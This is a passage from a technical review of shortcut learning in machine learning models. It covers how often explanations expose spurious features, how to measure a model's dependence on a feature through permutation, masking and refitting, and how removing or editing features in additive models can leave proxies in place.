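| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | 322 (3.2%) | 233 (23.3%) |

Each percentage is a share of the classes or features in one model, so "23% of classes" doesn't mean that 23% of image models have a shortcut. Every model in the table has at least 93 shortcuts. The counts also depend on how far down the ranking of features the search goes. *Salient ImageNet* found more spurious features among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, which suggests that a longer list would have turned up more.

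Different models are also not independent cases. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs that showed the spurious feature without the object, and found that many other networks trained on ImageNet made the same mistakes. They conclude that the mistakes come mainly from the training set. If 50 teams train on the same hummingbird pictures, a survey of their models could count bird feeders as a spurious feature up to 50 times.

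The training method still makes a difference. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared three networks with the same architecture. A vision transformer cuts each picture into patches, 196 in this case, and can process the picture with a patch missing. The researchers removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the largest fall from removing a patch outside the annotators' box around the object by the largest fall from removing a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

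Over the 26,317 pictures that all three networks classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a network trained on labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for two networks first trained on unlabelled pictures by different methods. The same three classes (space bar, puck and ping-pong ball) had the highest averages in every network. However, these objects are often tiny, and some of the boxes leave out part of the object. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a measure of reliance on what lies outside the box, which may or may not be spurious. Counting every picture with a ratio above 1 as a case of spurious reliance would give a high prevalence figure, partly because some objects are small.

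*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembles 124 spurious correlations that mislead models that process both images and text. For example, a model may take a person walking with ski poles to be skiing. The collection is useful for testing new models, but it doesn't show how common such errors are, because there is no total number of cases to compare the 124 against. Automatic searches could make systematic counts less laborious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search that needs no human labels. Its examples include hummingbirds and freight cars, two of the classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found harmful features by hand.

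### Models that developers explain

In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026) examined 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. Only 40 (18.8%) included any form of explainability. The same percentage tested a model on outside data, and none reported how well the model performed with noise, lower resolution or a change of scanner. The average AUC among the classification studies was 0.960, so most of these studies report high accuracy without the checks that might show where it comes from.

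The 18.8% could overestimate or underestimate how many teams looked for shortcuts. The reviewers recorded only whether each study used explainability methods, so a study that included a few heatmaps as illustrations would presumably count. Other teams may have examined heatmaps during development and left them out of the paper. The figure also covers only one medical specialty, and researchers in other fields may behave differently. A review that includes only studies using explanations, such as Ud Din and colleagues' assessment of 51 studies, can't provide this rate.

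Interviews reveal more about what happens inside companies. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and about 30 could describe how their organisations used explanations. The researchers selected the two groups on this basis, so the group sizes can't be used to estimate a rate of use.

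In the second group, the engineers who had built the models used explanations most. They used them to check a model before release and rarely showed them to the people affected by its decisions. Feature importance scores, usually based on Shapley values, were the most common type of explanation. Nobody reported deploying a method that explained a whole model. One company that analysed videos of drivers found heatmaps useful for a single video but had no way to combine them over 100 million frames. Some executives wanted explanations because their organisation had promised them in its principles, and in places explaining models had become a formality.

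*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), another interview study, found that many practitioners did not trust aggregate accuracy as the only check on a model, and that some needed explanations for legal audits. Both studies are more than six years old, and they describe practitioners' motives and habits better than they measure how often practitioners use explanations. For example, a team that wants explanations for an audit may run them on only a few of its models.

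### Explanations that reveal a problem

Auditing several models in the same way should show how often explanations uncover spurious features, at least in those models. DeGrave's group, which had earlier examined the covid-19 classifiers, audited five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). Two came from academic research, two came from smartphone apps, and the group built the fifth to resemble the winner of a public competition. For each classifier, they trained networks to produce two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, and noted the differences.

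All five classifiers responded to the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do. The audit also found features that doctors would not want a classifier to use, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. *More than skin deep* (2024), a summary from the University of Washington's Allen School, reports that pink skin around the lesion or hair influenced "one or more" of the classifiers. Darker images and cooler colours, which could result from lighting alone, affected the output of one classifier.

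The researchers audited only five classifiers and did not choose them at random. They wanted prominent ones, and the developers of some others declined to provide their models. If developers whose models have more faults are less willing to share them, the audited models would look better than the rest. The audited models could also be worse than the rest, since an old academic model may have faults that its successors no longer have.

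An audit can also raise false alarms. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, generated skin images that increased one medical feature at a time, such as pigmentation, and recorded how a classifier's score changed. They also ran the audit on 18 classifiers trained with shuffled labels, so that there was no real link between image and diagnosis to learn. Even these classifiers showed statistically significant responses, so an auditor who counted every such response as a discovery would report discoveries in models that had learned nothing about melanoma.

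The comparison with classifiers trained on shuffled labels made the real findings more convincing. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 21 classifiers that the researchers trained on two large datasets. After adjusting for the spread of each model's scores, the response was about four times as large as in the shuffled-label classifiers. But pigmentation is a legitimate sign of melanoma, so this result shows what the models use without showing that they are at fault. Turning up pigmentation also made other features of the lesion more prominent, so the response may not be due to pigmentation alone.

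Rahman and colleagues had trouble even building classifiers that relied on a known feature. One was supposed to detect a blue-white veil over the lesion, but its two groups of training images differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil. The audit failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance, and they traced the failure to this classifier. After they matched the training images on the other features, the audit identified the intended feature in all 16 classifiers, compared with 11 for concept activation vectors.

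False alarms and missed faults both distort a discovery rate. Let p be the share of models with a spurious feature, s the share of those that an explanation exposes, and f the share of sound models in which it raises a false alarm. The share of audits that report a problem is then

r = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose that 20 out of 100 models have a shortcut. If explanations expose half of them and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other 80, auditors will report problems in 10 + 8 = 18 models. Eight of those reports are wrong and ten shortcuts remain hidden, even though the reported rate of 18% is close to the true 20%. An analyst who knew the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f could recover the true rate p from the reported rate r as p = (r − f)/(s − f). The planted-shortcut experiments provide s and f for a tag or a stripe, but these values vary so much between cues and methods that nobody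 could safely apply them to an unknown fault in another model.

In a hospital project in Glasgow, Burns and colleagues showed clinicians the SHAP plots for two COPD models, and one of the sessions exposed the misplaced readmission window. That is a discovery rate of one in two, but with only two models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The team also worked on a third model, for COPD flare-ups, but presented only the other two as case studies.

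How often explanations uncover spurious features also depends on how thoroughly someone examines them. In *EXSUM* (2022), Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah tested conclusions people might draw from a few explanations of a model that judges whether a sentence is positive. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48, so a reader might expect words with an even more positive meaning to score at least as high, but only 3.1% of them did. Common words such as "the" and "of" should have almost no effect, but more than a third had values outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05. Rules based on ten explanations were also mostly unreliable.

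A quick inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts. If a shortcut affects 2% of cases, a random sample of ten explanations will include none of them 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). With 30 explanations, the chance is still 55%. A survey that counted models as free of shortcuts after such inspections would underestimate how common shortcuts are.

### Models that developers change

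The Glasgow team reported one fault, in a single model, and corrected it. For the audit of skin cancer classifiers, there is no matching record of developers changing their models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes the audit as giving developers "the chance to correct the problem", which leaves open whether any did.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) describes sessions in which 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour with Barlow, a tool that groups a model's errors by the visual features they share. All 14 could describe the features behind at least one of the two groups they inspected, and ten could do so for both. When asked how they would deal with the failures, they most often suggested collecting more data. Others proposed changing the network's architecture, usually to give it more capacity.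 These were only stated intentions, and some might never have been carried out, because collecting more medical images, for example, could take months and require a new ethics approval.

Bhatt and colleagues learned in their interviews that the company that analysed videos of drivers had one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. People often do both at once, and explanations showed that the cheek model was relying on the mouth. In response to such problems, the company redesigned its system to use separate neural networks for signs that experts considered important, such as closed eyes and yawns, and to combine their outputs in a simple model of drowsiness. Engineers could then see which sign was responsible for a prediction. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many models the company rebuilt in this way.

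The same example shows why how often teams change their models shouldn't be read as a measure of their diligence. Relying on the mouth was a fault in the cheek detector but acceptable in the smile detector, so a team may review a surprising explanation, decide that the feature is legitimate and correctly leave the model alone. A team may also abandon a model because of an explanation, and a survey of changes to released models would miss that decision.

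### Why published cases do not give a rate

A census of findings would audit every model in a defined set by the same method and report every result, including what the developers did next. None of the reviews, interviews and audits described above does this. Collecting more published discoveries would not show how often audits succeed, because the total number of audits would still be unknown. Ten discoveries could come from 20 audits, a rate of 50%, or from 2,000, a rate of 0.5%.

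Audits that find nothing are less likely to be published. Suppose that developers run 1,000 audits and 50 reveal a problem. They publish ten of the 50, because a surprising fault makes a good paper, and only five of the other 950. A reader would find 15 published audits, ten of which revealed a problem, and might conclude that explanations reveal a problem two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 5%. The distortion would be smaller if teams routinely reported audits that found nothing, as Burns and colleagues did for their model that predicts death within 12 months.

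Corrections during development have the opposite effect, because they hide cases where explanations were useful. The Glasgow fault was in an exploratory version of the readmission model. If the team had fixed it without writing about it, the final documentation would have described a sensible 90-day window, and an outside auditor would have concluded that the model never had a problem. If many teams do this, explanations may be helping to fix more faults than the published cases suggest. A low rate of discovery in finished models could then mean that teams had already used explanations to find and fix the faults.

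Other methods also find many faults before anyone uses explanations. Ramadan and colleagues identified leaked diagnosis codes by reading the papers. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes a program that checks the source code of an analysis, without running it, for places where information from the test data reaches the training process. The paper reports that such leakage is common in public notebooks and often hard to spot by hand. If a developer runs a check like this first, a SHAP plot will have fewer faults left to reveal, so explanations will seem less productive even though they may be just as capable of exposing a fault.

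It is harder to tell how much explanations contributed when researchers also had other evidence. Zech and colleagues saw both the heatmaps and the drop in performance at another hospital, and the Glasgow discovery depended on the clinicians' knowledge as well as the SHAP plot. To measure what explanations add, researchers would have to give similar teams the same faulty models, with and without explanations, and compare how many faults each team found and corrected.

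Banks may be in the best position to supply the missing totals for how many model reviews used explanations. The data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed said that regulations require financial organisations to audit every deployed machine learning model internally. If those audits record whether anyone used an explanation, what it revealed and what changed afterwards, they would include the reviews that found no problem as well as those that did.

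## Measuring a model's dependence on a feature directly

An explanation gives developers only a hypothesis, because a heatmap can highlight a tag that the model hardly uses, and an importance chart can fail to show a field that it depends on heavily. Before retraining, developers can test the hypothesis by changing the feature, or the data around it, and measuring how the predictions change. Repeating these tests after retraining shows whether the repair worked.

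### Changing the feature

The simplest test is to change one feature of a real case, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's two predictions. In the one-feature transfer model, changing a patient from "transferred" to "not transferred" lowers the predicted risk from 30% to 5%. The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for planted tags is a test of this kind.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe two standard ways to apply the test to a whole dataset. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot traces one patient's prediction as the software moves the feature through its range. A partial dependence plot shows the average of these curves:

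PDj(x) = (1/N) Σ f(patient i with feature j set to x)

N is the number of patients and f is the model. The average can hide a strong dependence. If being transferred raised the predicted risk by ten points for surgical patients and lowered it by ten points for an equal number of medical patients, the partial dependence plot would be flat, but some ICE curves would slope up and others down.

Proxies can make a model's dependence on a feature look too small. Suppose again that the records contain a field for the referring hospital, and that the model gives this field and the transfer flag a coefficient of 1.05 each. Changing the flag alone lowers a transferred patient's risk from 30% to 13%. The developer has to change both fields to see the full drop to 5%.

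Like some SHAP calculations, changing only the flag creates an impossible patient, one who has a referring hospital but was never transferred. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy as features, where the test would require predictions for pregnant men.

### Permuting the feature

Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy. The software shuffles one column of the data so that each patient receives another patient's value, and records how much the loss rises:

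VIj = (1/N) Σ [ L(yi, f(patient i with feature j shuffled)) − L(yi, f(patient i)) ]

L is the loss and yi is patient i's outcome. At the first invented hospital, shuffling the transfer flag raises the average log loss from 0.281 to about 0.365, so the flag's importance is 0.084.

The result depends on which data the developer uses for the test. Suppose that 5% of patients at the second hospital die, whether or not they came by transfer. Shuffling the flag there leaves the expected loss unchanged, because the flag is unrelated to death at that hospital. The flag's importance is zero, although the model still gives transferred patients six times the risk of everyone else. A low score can therefore mean that the feature doesn't improve predictions on the test data, even if the model relies on it.

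Correlated features also distort the score. When the model also includes the referring-hospital field, shuffling only the transfer flag creates an impossible combination of the two in about 32% of rows, and the flag's importance falls to 0.021, a quarter of its earlier value.

In more flexible models, shuffling often overstates the importance of correlated features instead. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features, five of which had the same true effect. When they made two of those five strongly correlated, the pair ranked above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. Shuffling had produced inputs far from any training data, where the models' predictions were erratic.

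Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in a well-known dataset of house values in 506 Boston districts. In a linear regression with interactions, shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. Guessing the average value for every district would give an error of only about 84. When they instead predicted each feature from the others and shuffled only the part left over, which keeps the new values plausible, the importance fell from 220 to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data showed much less distortion.

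*TRIP* (2025) presents a statistical test for whether correlation has inflated a permutation score. Restricted shuffling, however, measures only the information that no other feature contains, so an exact copy of the transfer flag would score zero even if the model relied on it.

### Masking part of an image

With images, researchers can cover a region instead of shuffling a column. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the parts of medical images that doctors need for a diagnosis. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection, labelled for five conditions. They made five versions of the dataset. One kept the full images, two removed the lungs, and two kept only the lungs. Each pair had one version cut along the outline of the lungs and one cut along a rectangle around them. They trained separate networks on each version and tested them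 on all five.

Networks trained on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. The area outside the lungs therefore contains a good deal of information about the diagnosis, but a network trained on full images may not use it. To check, Sourget and colleagues tested the full-image networks on masked images. For all five conditions, these networks did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible.

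A radiology resident also read a sample of the images. In those with the lungs masked, he found only two of 35 cases of the conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which stays visible when a mask covers only the lungs.

Masks can mislead in several ways. A mask that follows the lungs' outline still shows their shape, so the researchers also used rectangles. Some legitimate evidence, such as an enlarged heart, lies outside the lungs. A network trained on full X-rays may also score poorly on lungs alone partly because images with most of the body blacked out differ from its training data.

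A shortcut can also lie inside the region that doctors use. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina, some showing glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc with the size of the cup inside it. Networks that saw only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 or lower for networks trained and tested without it, which is consistent with using the disc as doctors do. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks apparently responded to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Enlarging the area also exposed a ring of surrounding tissue, which may have contributed to the result. A SHAP heatmap had highlighted the disc but did not reveal this problem.

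### Refitting without the feature

Developers can also retrain the model without the feature and compare the two losses. In the transfer example, the loss rises from 0.281 to 0.325, an importance of 0.044. This is about half the permutation score, because the retrained model predicts the average risk, whereas the original model, given shuffled data, confidently predicts the wrong risk for many patients. For ordinary linear regression with unrelated features, Hooker and Mentch's formulas show that the permutation score is twice the retraining score.

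Refitting avoids impossible patients, but it measures how well a new model can do without the feature, not how the original model used it. If the referring-hospital field stays in the data, the refitted model can recover the transfer flag from it, and the loss doesn't rise. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, they found temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model, presumably because the season and other fields supplied much of the same information.

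### Testing where the correlation has changed

All these tests alter the model's inputs or training. Developers can instead look for data in which the feature no longer predicts the target. The one-feature model's AUC falls from about 0.72 at the first hospital to 0.5 at the second. Transfers at the second hospital have the same 5% death rate as everyone else, but the model still predicts 30% for them.

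Researchers can construct such a test by selecting images. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, chose PadChest images so that every patient with an enlarged heart had an X-ray taken from front to back and every healthy person had one from back to front. Their network was 97.9% accurate on validation images with the same pattern. When they swapped the directions, accuracy fell to about 40%. A network that used only the direction would have been wrong almost every time, so this one probably used some anatomy as well.

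In *SpurBreast* (2025), models trained on breast MRI scans reached almost 100% accuracy in validation but about 50% in testing when the spurious feature was the strength of the scanner's magnetic field or the vertical alignment of the image. With other spurious features, test accuracy stayed above 70%, so the loss of accuracy depends on the feature as well as on the correlation in the data.

Testing a model on data from another hospital is less specific because many things change at once. On an outside collection, Sourget and colleagues' full-image networks had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72 for the five chest conditions. Networks trained on only the lungs had lower AUCs, 0.53 to 0.60, even though they could not have used anything outside the lungs.

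Testing on data where the correlation is reversed can also mislead, because it can miss a repair that overshoots. Suppose a repair gives transfer a coefficient of −2.10. The model would look excellent at a hospital where transferred patients do unusually well, but it would still depend on transfer. Developers should therefore also test on data where the feature carries no information, and measure the model's reliance on it directly.

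Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use a measure that counts reliance in either direction. In one experiment, they trained a language model to recommend one of two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, while seven other fields, such as the age of the building, merely correlated with it. The researchers replaced those seven fields in a hotel's description and compared the model's scores for the two versions. If mn is the difference for pair n, the measure is

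E = (1/N) Σ mn²

Differences of 2 and −2 average to zero, but their mean square is 4. E is zero only if replacing the seven fields never changes the model's score.

### Comparing accuracy by group

Developers who have data from only one hospital can divide the patients into groups by class and spurious feature, which requires a group label for each patient. Suppose the first hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, so the one-feature model flags all the transferred patients and nobody else. A repaired model uses the severity of the illness instead. The table gives invented accuracies for both models on the hospital's 1,000 patients.

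| | Transferred | Not transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 60 patients: one-feature 100%, repaired 70% | 40 patients: one-feature 0%, repaired 60% |
| Survived | 140 patients: one-feature 0%, repaired 80% | 760 patients: one-feature 100%, repaired 80% |

Average-group accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. For the one-feature model, the average is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100)/4 = 50% and the worst is 0%. For the repaired model, the average is (70 + 60 + 80 + 80)/4 = 72.5% and the worst is 60%.

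The one-feature model scores higher on ordinary accuracy, which counts every patient equally, by 82.0% to 78.6%. A model that flagged nobody would score even higher, at 90%, because only 100 patients died, but its average-group accuracy would be 50%.

Small groups make these measures noisy. If one of the four groups has only two patients, a single changed prediction moves the average-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy also tends to come out too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in all four groups and each group has ten test patients, the worst group will score about 67% on average. Delzer and Bender kept the shortcut in their validation data, as it would be in practice, and found that choosing models and training settings this way was unreliable because the smallest groups had too few examples.

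### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

A model can also be less accurate for one group because the disease is harder to recognise in that group or the labels are worse. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) try to separate these causes from a shortcut. They add a second output to a diagnostic network and train it to predict an attribute, such as the patient's age. The training signal from this output makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, while reversing the signal's sign makes them encode it less.

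For effusion on chest X-rays, the researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 strengths of this signal and five random starts for each. They then froze each network and measured how accurately a simple predictor could estimate age from the network's internal features. They also measured unfairness, meaning how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with age. If unfairness rises as the networks encode age more strongly, they are probably using age as a shortcut.

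In the original data, patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than the others. The correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness was −0.22. A larger error means weaker encoding of age, so the negative correlation means that unfairness tended to be greater when age was encoded more strongly, which indicates a shortcut. When Brown and colleagues removed patients from the training data to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

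How strongly a network encoded age predicted unfairness poorly on its own. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, accuracy varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, but by 47% after training on the data with the wider gap.

A skin-condition model gave a less clear result. Patients with acne in its data were much younger than the others, and the model encoded age and performed unequally across ages. But the correlation was −0.18 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the unequal performance. A weak shortcut remains possible, because the correlation is close to the −0.22 that counted as a detection for effusion. The method tests whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size. It also requires attribute labels, many retrained networks and groups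 large enough to measure unfairness.

### Why ordinary validation can reject a repair

A successful repair can lower accuracy on data that still contain the shortcut, as it does at the first hospital. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients at the second hospital are transfers, that 5% of transfers and 5% of other patients die, and that the accuracies in the table hold there too. The one-feature model would then classify 590 patients correctly and the repaired model 792. But a developer who chose the model with the higher accuracy on held-out patients from the first hospital would keep the one-feature model. The same mistake can affect smaller decisions, such as when to stop training or how heavily to penalise the shortcut.

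*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this conflict in real data. The researchers trained many versions of a tumour detector for tissue images, varying the random start and the length of training. Versions that did better on data like the training set often did worse on data from a new source. Similar conflicts appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. Some earlier studies had missed the pattern because they compared only models trained for a fixed time. But when new data differs only mildly from familiar data, performance on both often rises together.

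Vision-language models can show the same trade-off. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, as the training data included more images with misleading cues, two models became more accurate on such images but less accurate on ordinary ones.

Developers can avoid this mistake by comparing models on data from another site, or by comparing their average-group or worst-group accuracy. In the transfer example, the repaired model scores higher on both group measures, even on the first hospital's data. Developers who use a second site to choose the model need a third to estimate how well it will perform, because they picked the version that happened to do best at the second.

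### What evidence a repair needs

Retraining can lower accuracy on the old data by removing the model's reliance on the feature or by damaging the model, so lower accuracy does not prove that the repair worked. Developers need to show that the model performs well where the correlation has changed, and that its predictions hardly move when they change the feature and its proxies together. A model that predicts 10% for everyone passes the second test, but it cannot rank patients and predicts twice the actual death rate at the second hospital. Developers therefore also need to check calibration by comparing predicted with observed risk separately for transferred patients and for others.

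Rerunning a detector after the repair gives weaker evidence than measuring dependence directly, because a successfully repaired network may still encode an attribute that it no longer uses. Cajas and colleagues' software takes this approach with its tests of embeddings.

The effects on each group need to be measured separately, because the gap between groups can shrink when a model gets worse for all of them. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained models to have similar detection and false-alarm rates for Black patients and others. For urinary tract infections in young children, the constraint greatly reduced the gap, but the share of infections that the neural network detected fell from 53% to about 1%. Its AUC was still 0.65, which suggests that a different threshold might have recovered some of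 the cases. Models of bleeding risk lost almost no accuracy under the same constraint.

The constraint also changed which features had the largest SHAP values, sometimes differently for the two groups. After reducing a model's reliance on one feature, developers should therefore test the features that gained importance, because the model may have replaced one shortcut with another.

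## Removing, editing or discounting a feature

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on a feature is to delete that feature from the data and retrain the model. In an additive model, developers can instead keep the feature during training and then change its term by hand, leaving the other terms as they are. They can also discount the feature by training the model to rely more on features that clinicians already accept as risk factors. All of these methods can leave the model using the same information through other features.

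### Removing a feature and its proxies

Removing a feature from a linear model fixes its coefficient at zero, and retraining refits the others. Much of the removed feature's weight can then shift to a proxy, a remaining feature from which the model can recover the removed one.

Suppose the first invented hospital also records whether a patient's first-day laboratory results are missing. They are missing for 180 of the 200 transferred patients, because the referring hospital has already done their tests, and for 40 of the 800 others. Within each group, the death rate is the same whether or not results are missing, at 30% for transferred patients and 5% for the others. A model trained on both fields gives transfer its usual coefficient of 2.10 and missing results a coefficient of zero.

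The developer now deletes the transfer flag and refits. Of the 220 patients with missing results, 56 died (54 transferred patients and two others). Of the remaining 780, 44 died. Training therefore arrives at

a = ln(44/736) ≈ −2.82

b = ln(56/164) − ln(44/736) ≈ 1.74

where b is now the coefficient for missing results.

| Fields in the model | Average log loss | AUC | Average predicted risk, transferred | Average predicted risk, others |
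|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer flag | 0.281 | 0.72 | 30% | 5% |
| Missing results only | 0.294 | 0.69 | 23% | 7% |
| Neither | 0.325 | 0.50 | 10% | 10% |

The proxy recovers about 70% of the reduction in log loss that the transfer flag had provided. It also creates new errors. The model now predicts a 25% risk of death for the 40 patients who were not transferred but have missing results, although only 5% of such patients die.

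Developers can look for proxies by training a second model to predict the deleted feature from the remaining ones. Orange's *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* (2023), a tutorial for a data-analysis program, reports high accuracy when predicting a person's sex this way. The accuracy needs to be compared with that of always guessing the most common value. In the transfer example, predicting transfer status from missing results is right for 94% of patients, but guessing "not transferred" for everyone would be right for 80%. Even high accuracy doesn't show that the model trained without the feature actually recovers it, only that it could.

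Deleting every proxy is rarely practical in a hospital record with hundreds of fields, because many proxies also carry medical information. Caruana and colleagues mention two other possible repairs for the neural networks in the original pneumonia project. The project could have left patients with asthma out of the training data, and the networks would then have had to predict these patients' risk from what they learned from everyone else. It could also have relabelled patients with asthma as deaths to reflect the care they needed, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this confuses needing care with dying.

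### Keeping the feature and editing its term

In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends that developers keep suspect features in the model, let it "become as biased as it can be", and delete or edit the terms after seeing what it has learned. Caruana also advises against selecting features before the first round of training.

The transfer example shows why this can work. When both fields are present, training assigns the whole effect to transfer, and the coefficient for missing results is zero. If the developer then deletes the transfer term without refitting, that coefficient stays at zero, so none of the transfer effect remains in the model. If the developer instead deletes the transfer field before training, the coefficient for missing results rises to 1.74. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022)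 note in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* that it persists even with unlimited data.

Caruana and colleagues centre each term on zero so that developers can delete one without biasing the predictions. Deleting a centred term leaves the average log-odds unchanged but can change the average probability. With the transfer term deleted, every patient in the example has log-odds of −2.52, which is a risk of 7.4%, but 10% of the patients die. After a large edit, developers should therefore reset the baseline, here to −2.20.

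The advice works only if training assigns the effect to the right term, which may not happen when two features are nearly identical. If training splits the effect equally between the transfer flag and the referring-hospital field, as in the earlier example, deleting the flag's term leaves a coefficient of 1.05 on the other field, and the model still predicts nearly three times the odds of death for transferred patients. The developer has to edit both terms and any pairwise terms that involve them.

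Editing can't supply information that the data lack, either. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But most of the patients with asthma received intensive care, so the data don't show how much higher their risk would have been without it, and whoever redraws the term has to choose the size of the increase.

The method also needs a model with separable terms. Concept bottleneck models are neural networks that first predict named concepts and then base the final prediction on them, so developers can delete individual concepts. But according to *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* (2025), deleting unwanted concepts after training is not enough if the network has learned them mixed together with other concepts or if its list of concepts is incomplete.

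### GAM Changer

Editing a shape function used to require writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit additive models in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to the value at either end, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the selected part only rise or only fall, while changing it as little as possible.

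After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a chosen group such as women. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. It saves each edit with the time and a note on the reason. The user can undo any edit and must confirm all of them before saving the model.

A doctor on the team used it to edit a model that predicts sepsis in children, which was trained on data from 26,564 patients and had an AUC of 0.865. Predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the doctor replaced the peak with a straight line. The doctor also levelled a dip between 103 and 104°F, which could have made some feverish children look healthier than they were. The doctor raised the predicted risk for very low blood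 pressure, even though many of those readings are probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case.

These edits make the curves more plausible, but they do not fix the problem with the target. The model predicts whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so it learned from doctors' decisions as well as from the disease.

The team also edited a model trained on the pneumonia data. They set the asthma term to zero and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had fallen to that of people 30 years younger. Of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, the age edit affected 28 and caused two more errors, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Even a serious mistake in a group this small would barely change overall accuracy, so the separate figures for affected patients matter. The program listed gender among the features most closely linked to the selected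 ages, so most of the 28 were probably women.

Seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment. They rated its ease of use 6.1 out of 7 on average, but they had volunteered through the website of a software library for additive models and already used such models at work. Several were already correcting odd patterns in other ways. One removed features whose curves looked wrong, and another worked with a legal compliance team that decided which features to keep, but in both cases the model can still use the remaining features as proxies for the removed ones.

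The participants disagreed about what needed correcting. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay a loan than people with slightly more debt. Five participants thought this made sense, perhaps because people with no debt have little experience of borrowing. Two of them still flattened the curve, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another participant preferred retraining to editing by hand, and one worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't prevent harmful edits. They planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but their paper gives no evidence that editing improved patients' care.

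### When removal lowers accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy because the remaining features are too noisy, or because the removal damages them, as when cutting out a photograph's background also cuts into the object. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that accuracy can fall even when neither is true, if a model has more features than training examples.

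They consider a target y and a spurious feature s that both depend exactly on a set of core features, z:

y = θ · z and s = β · z

The spurious feature therefore adds no information. With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which researchers believe is roughly what happens in neural networks.

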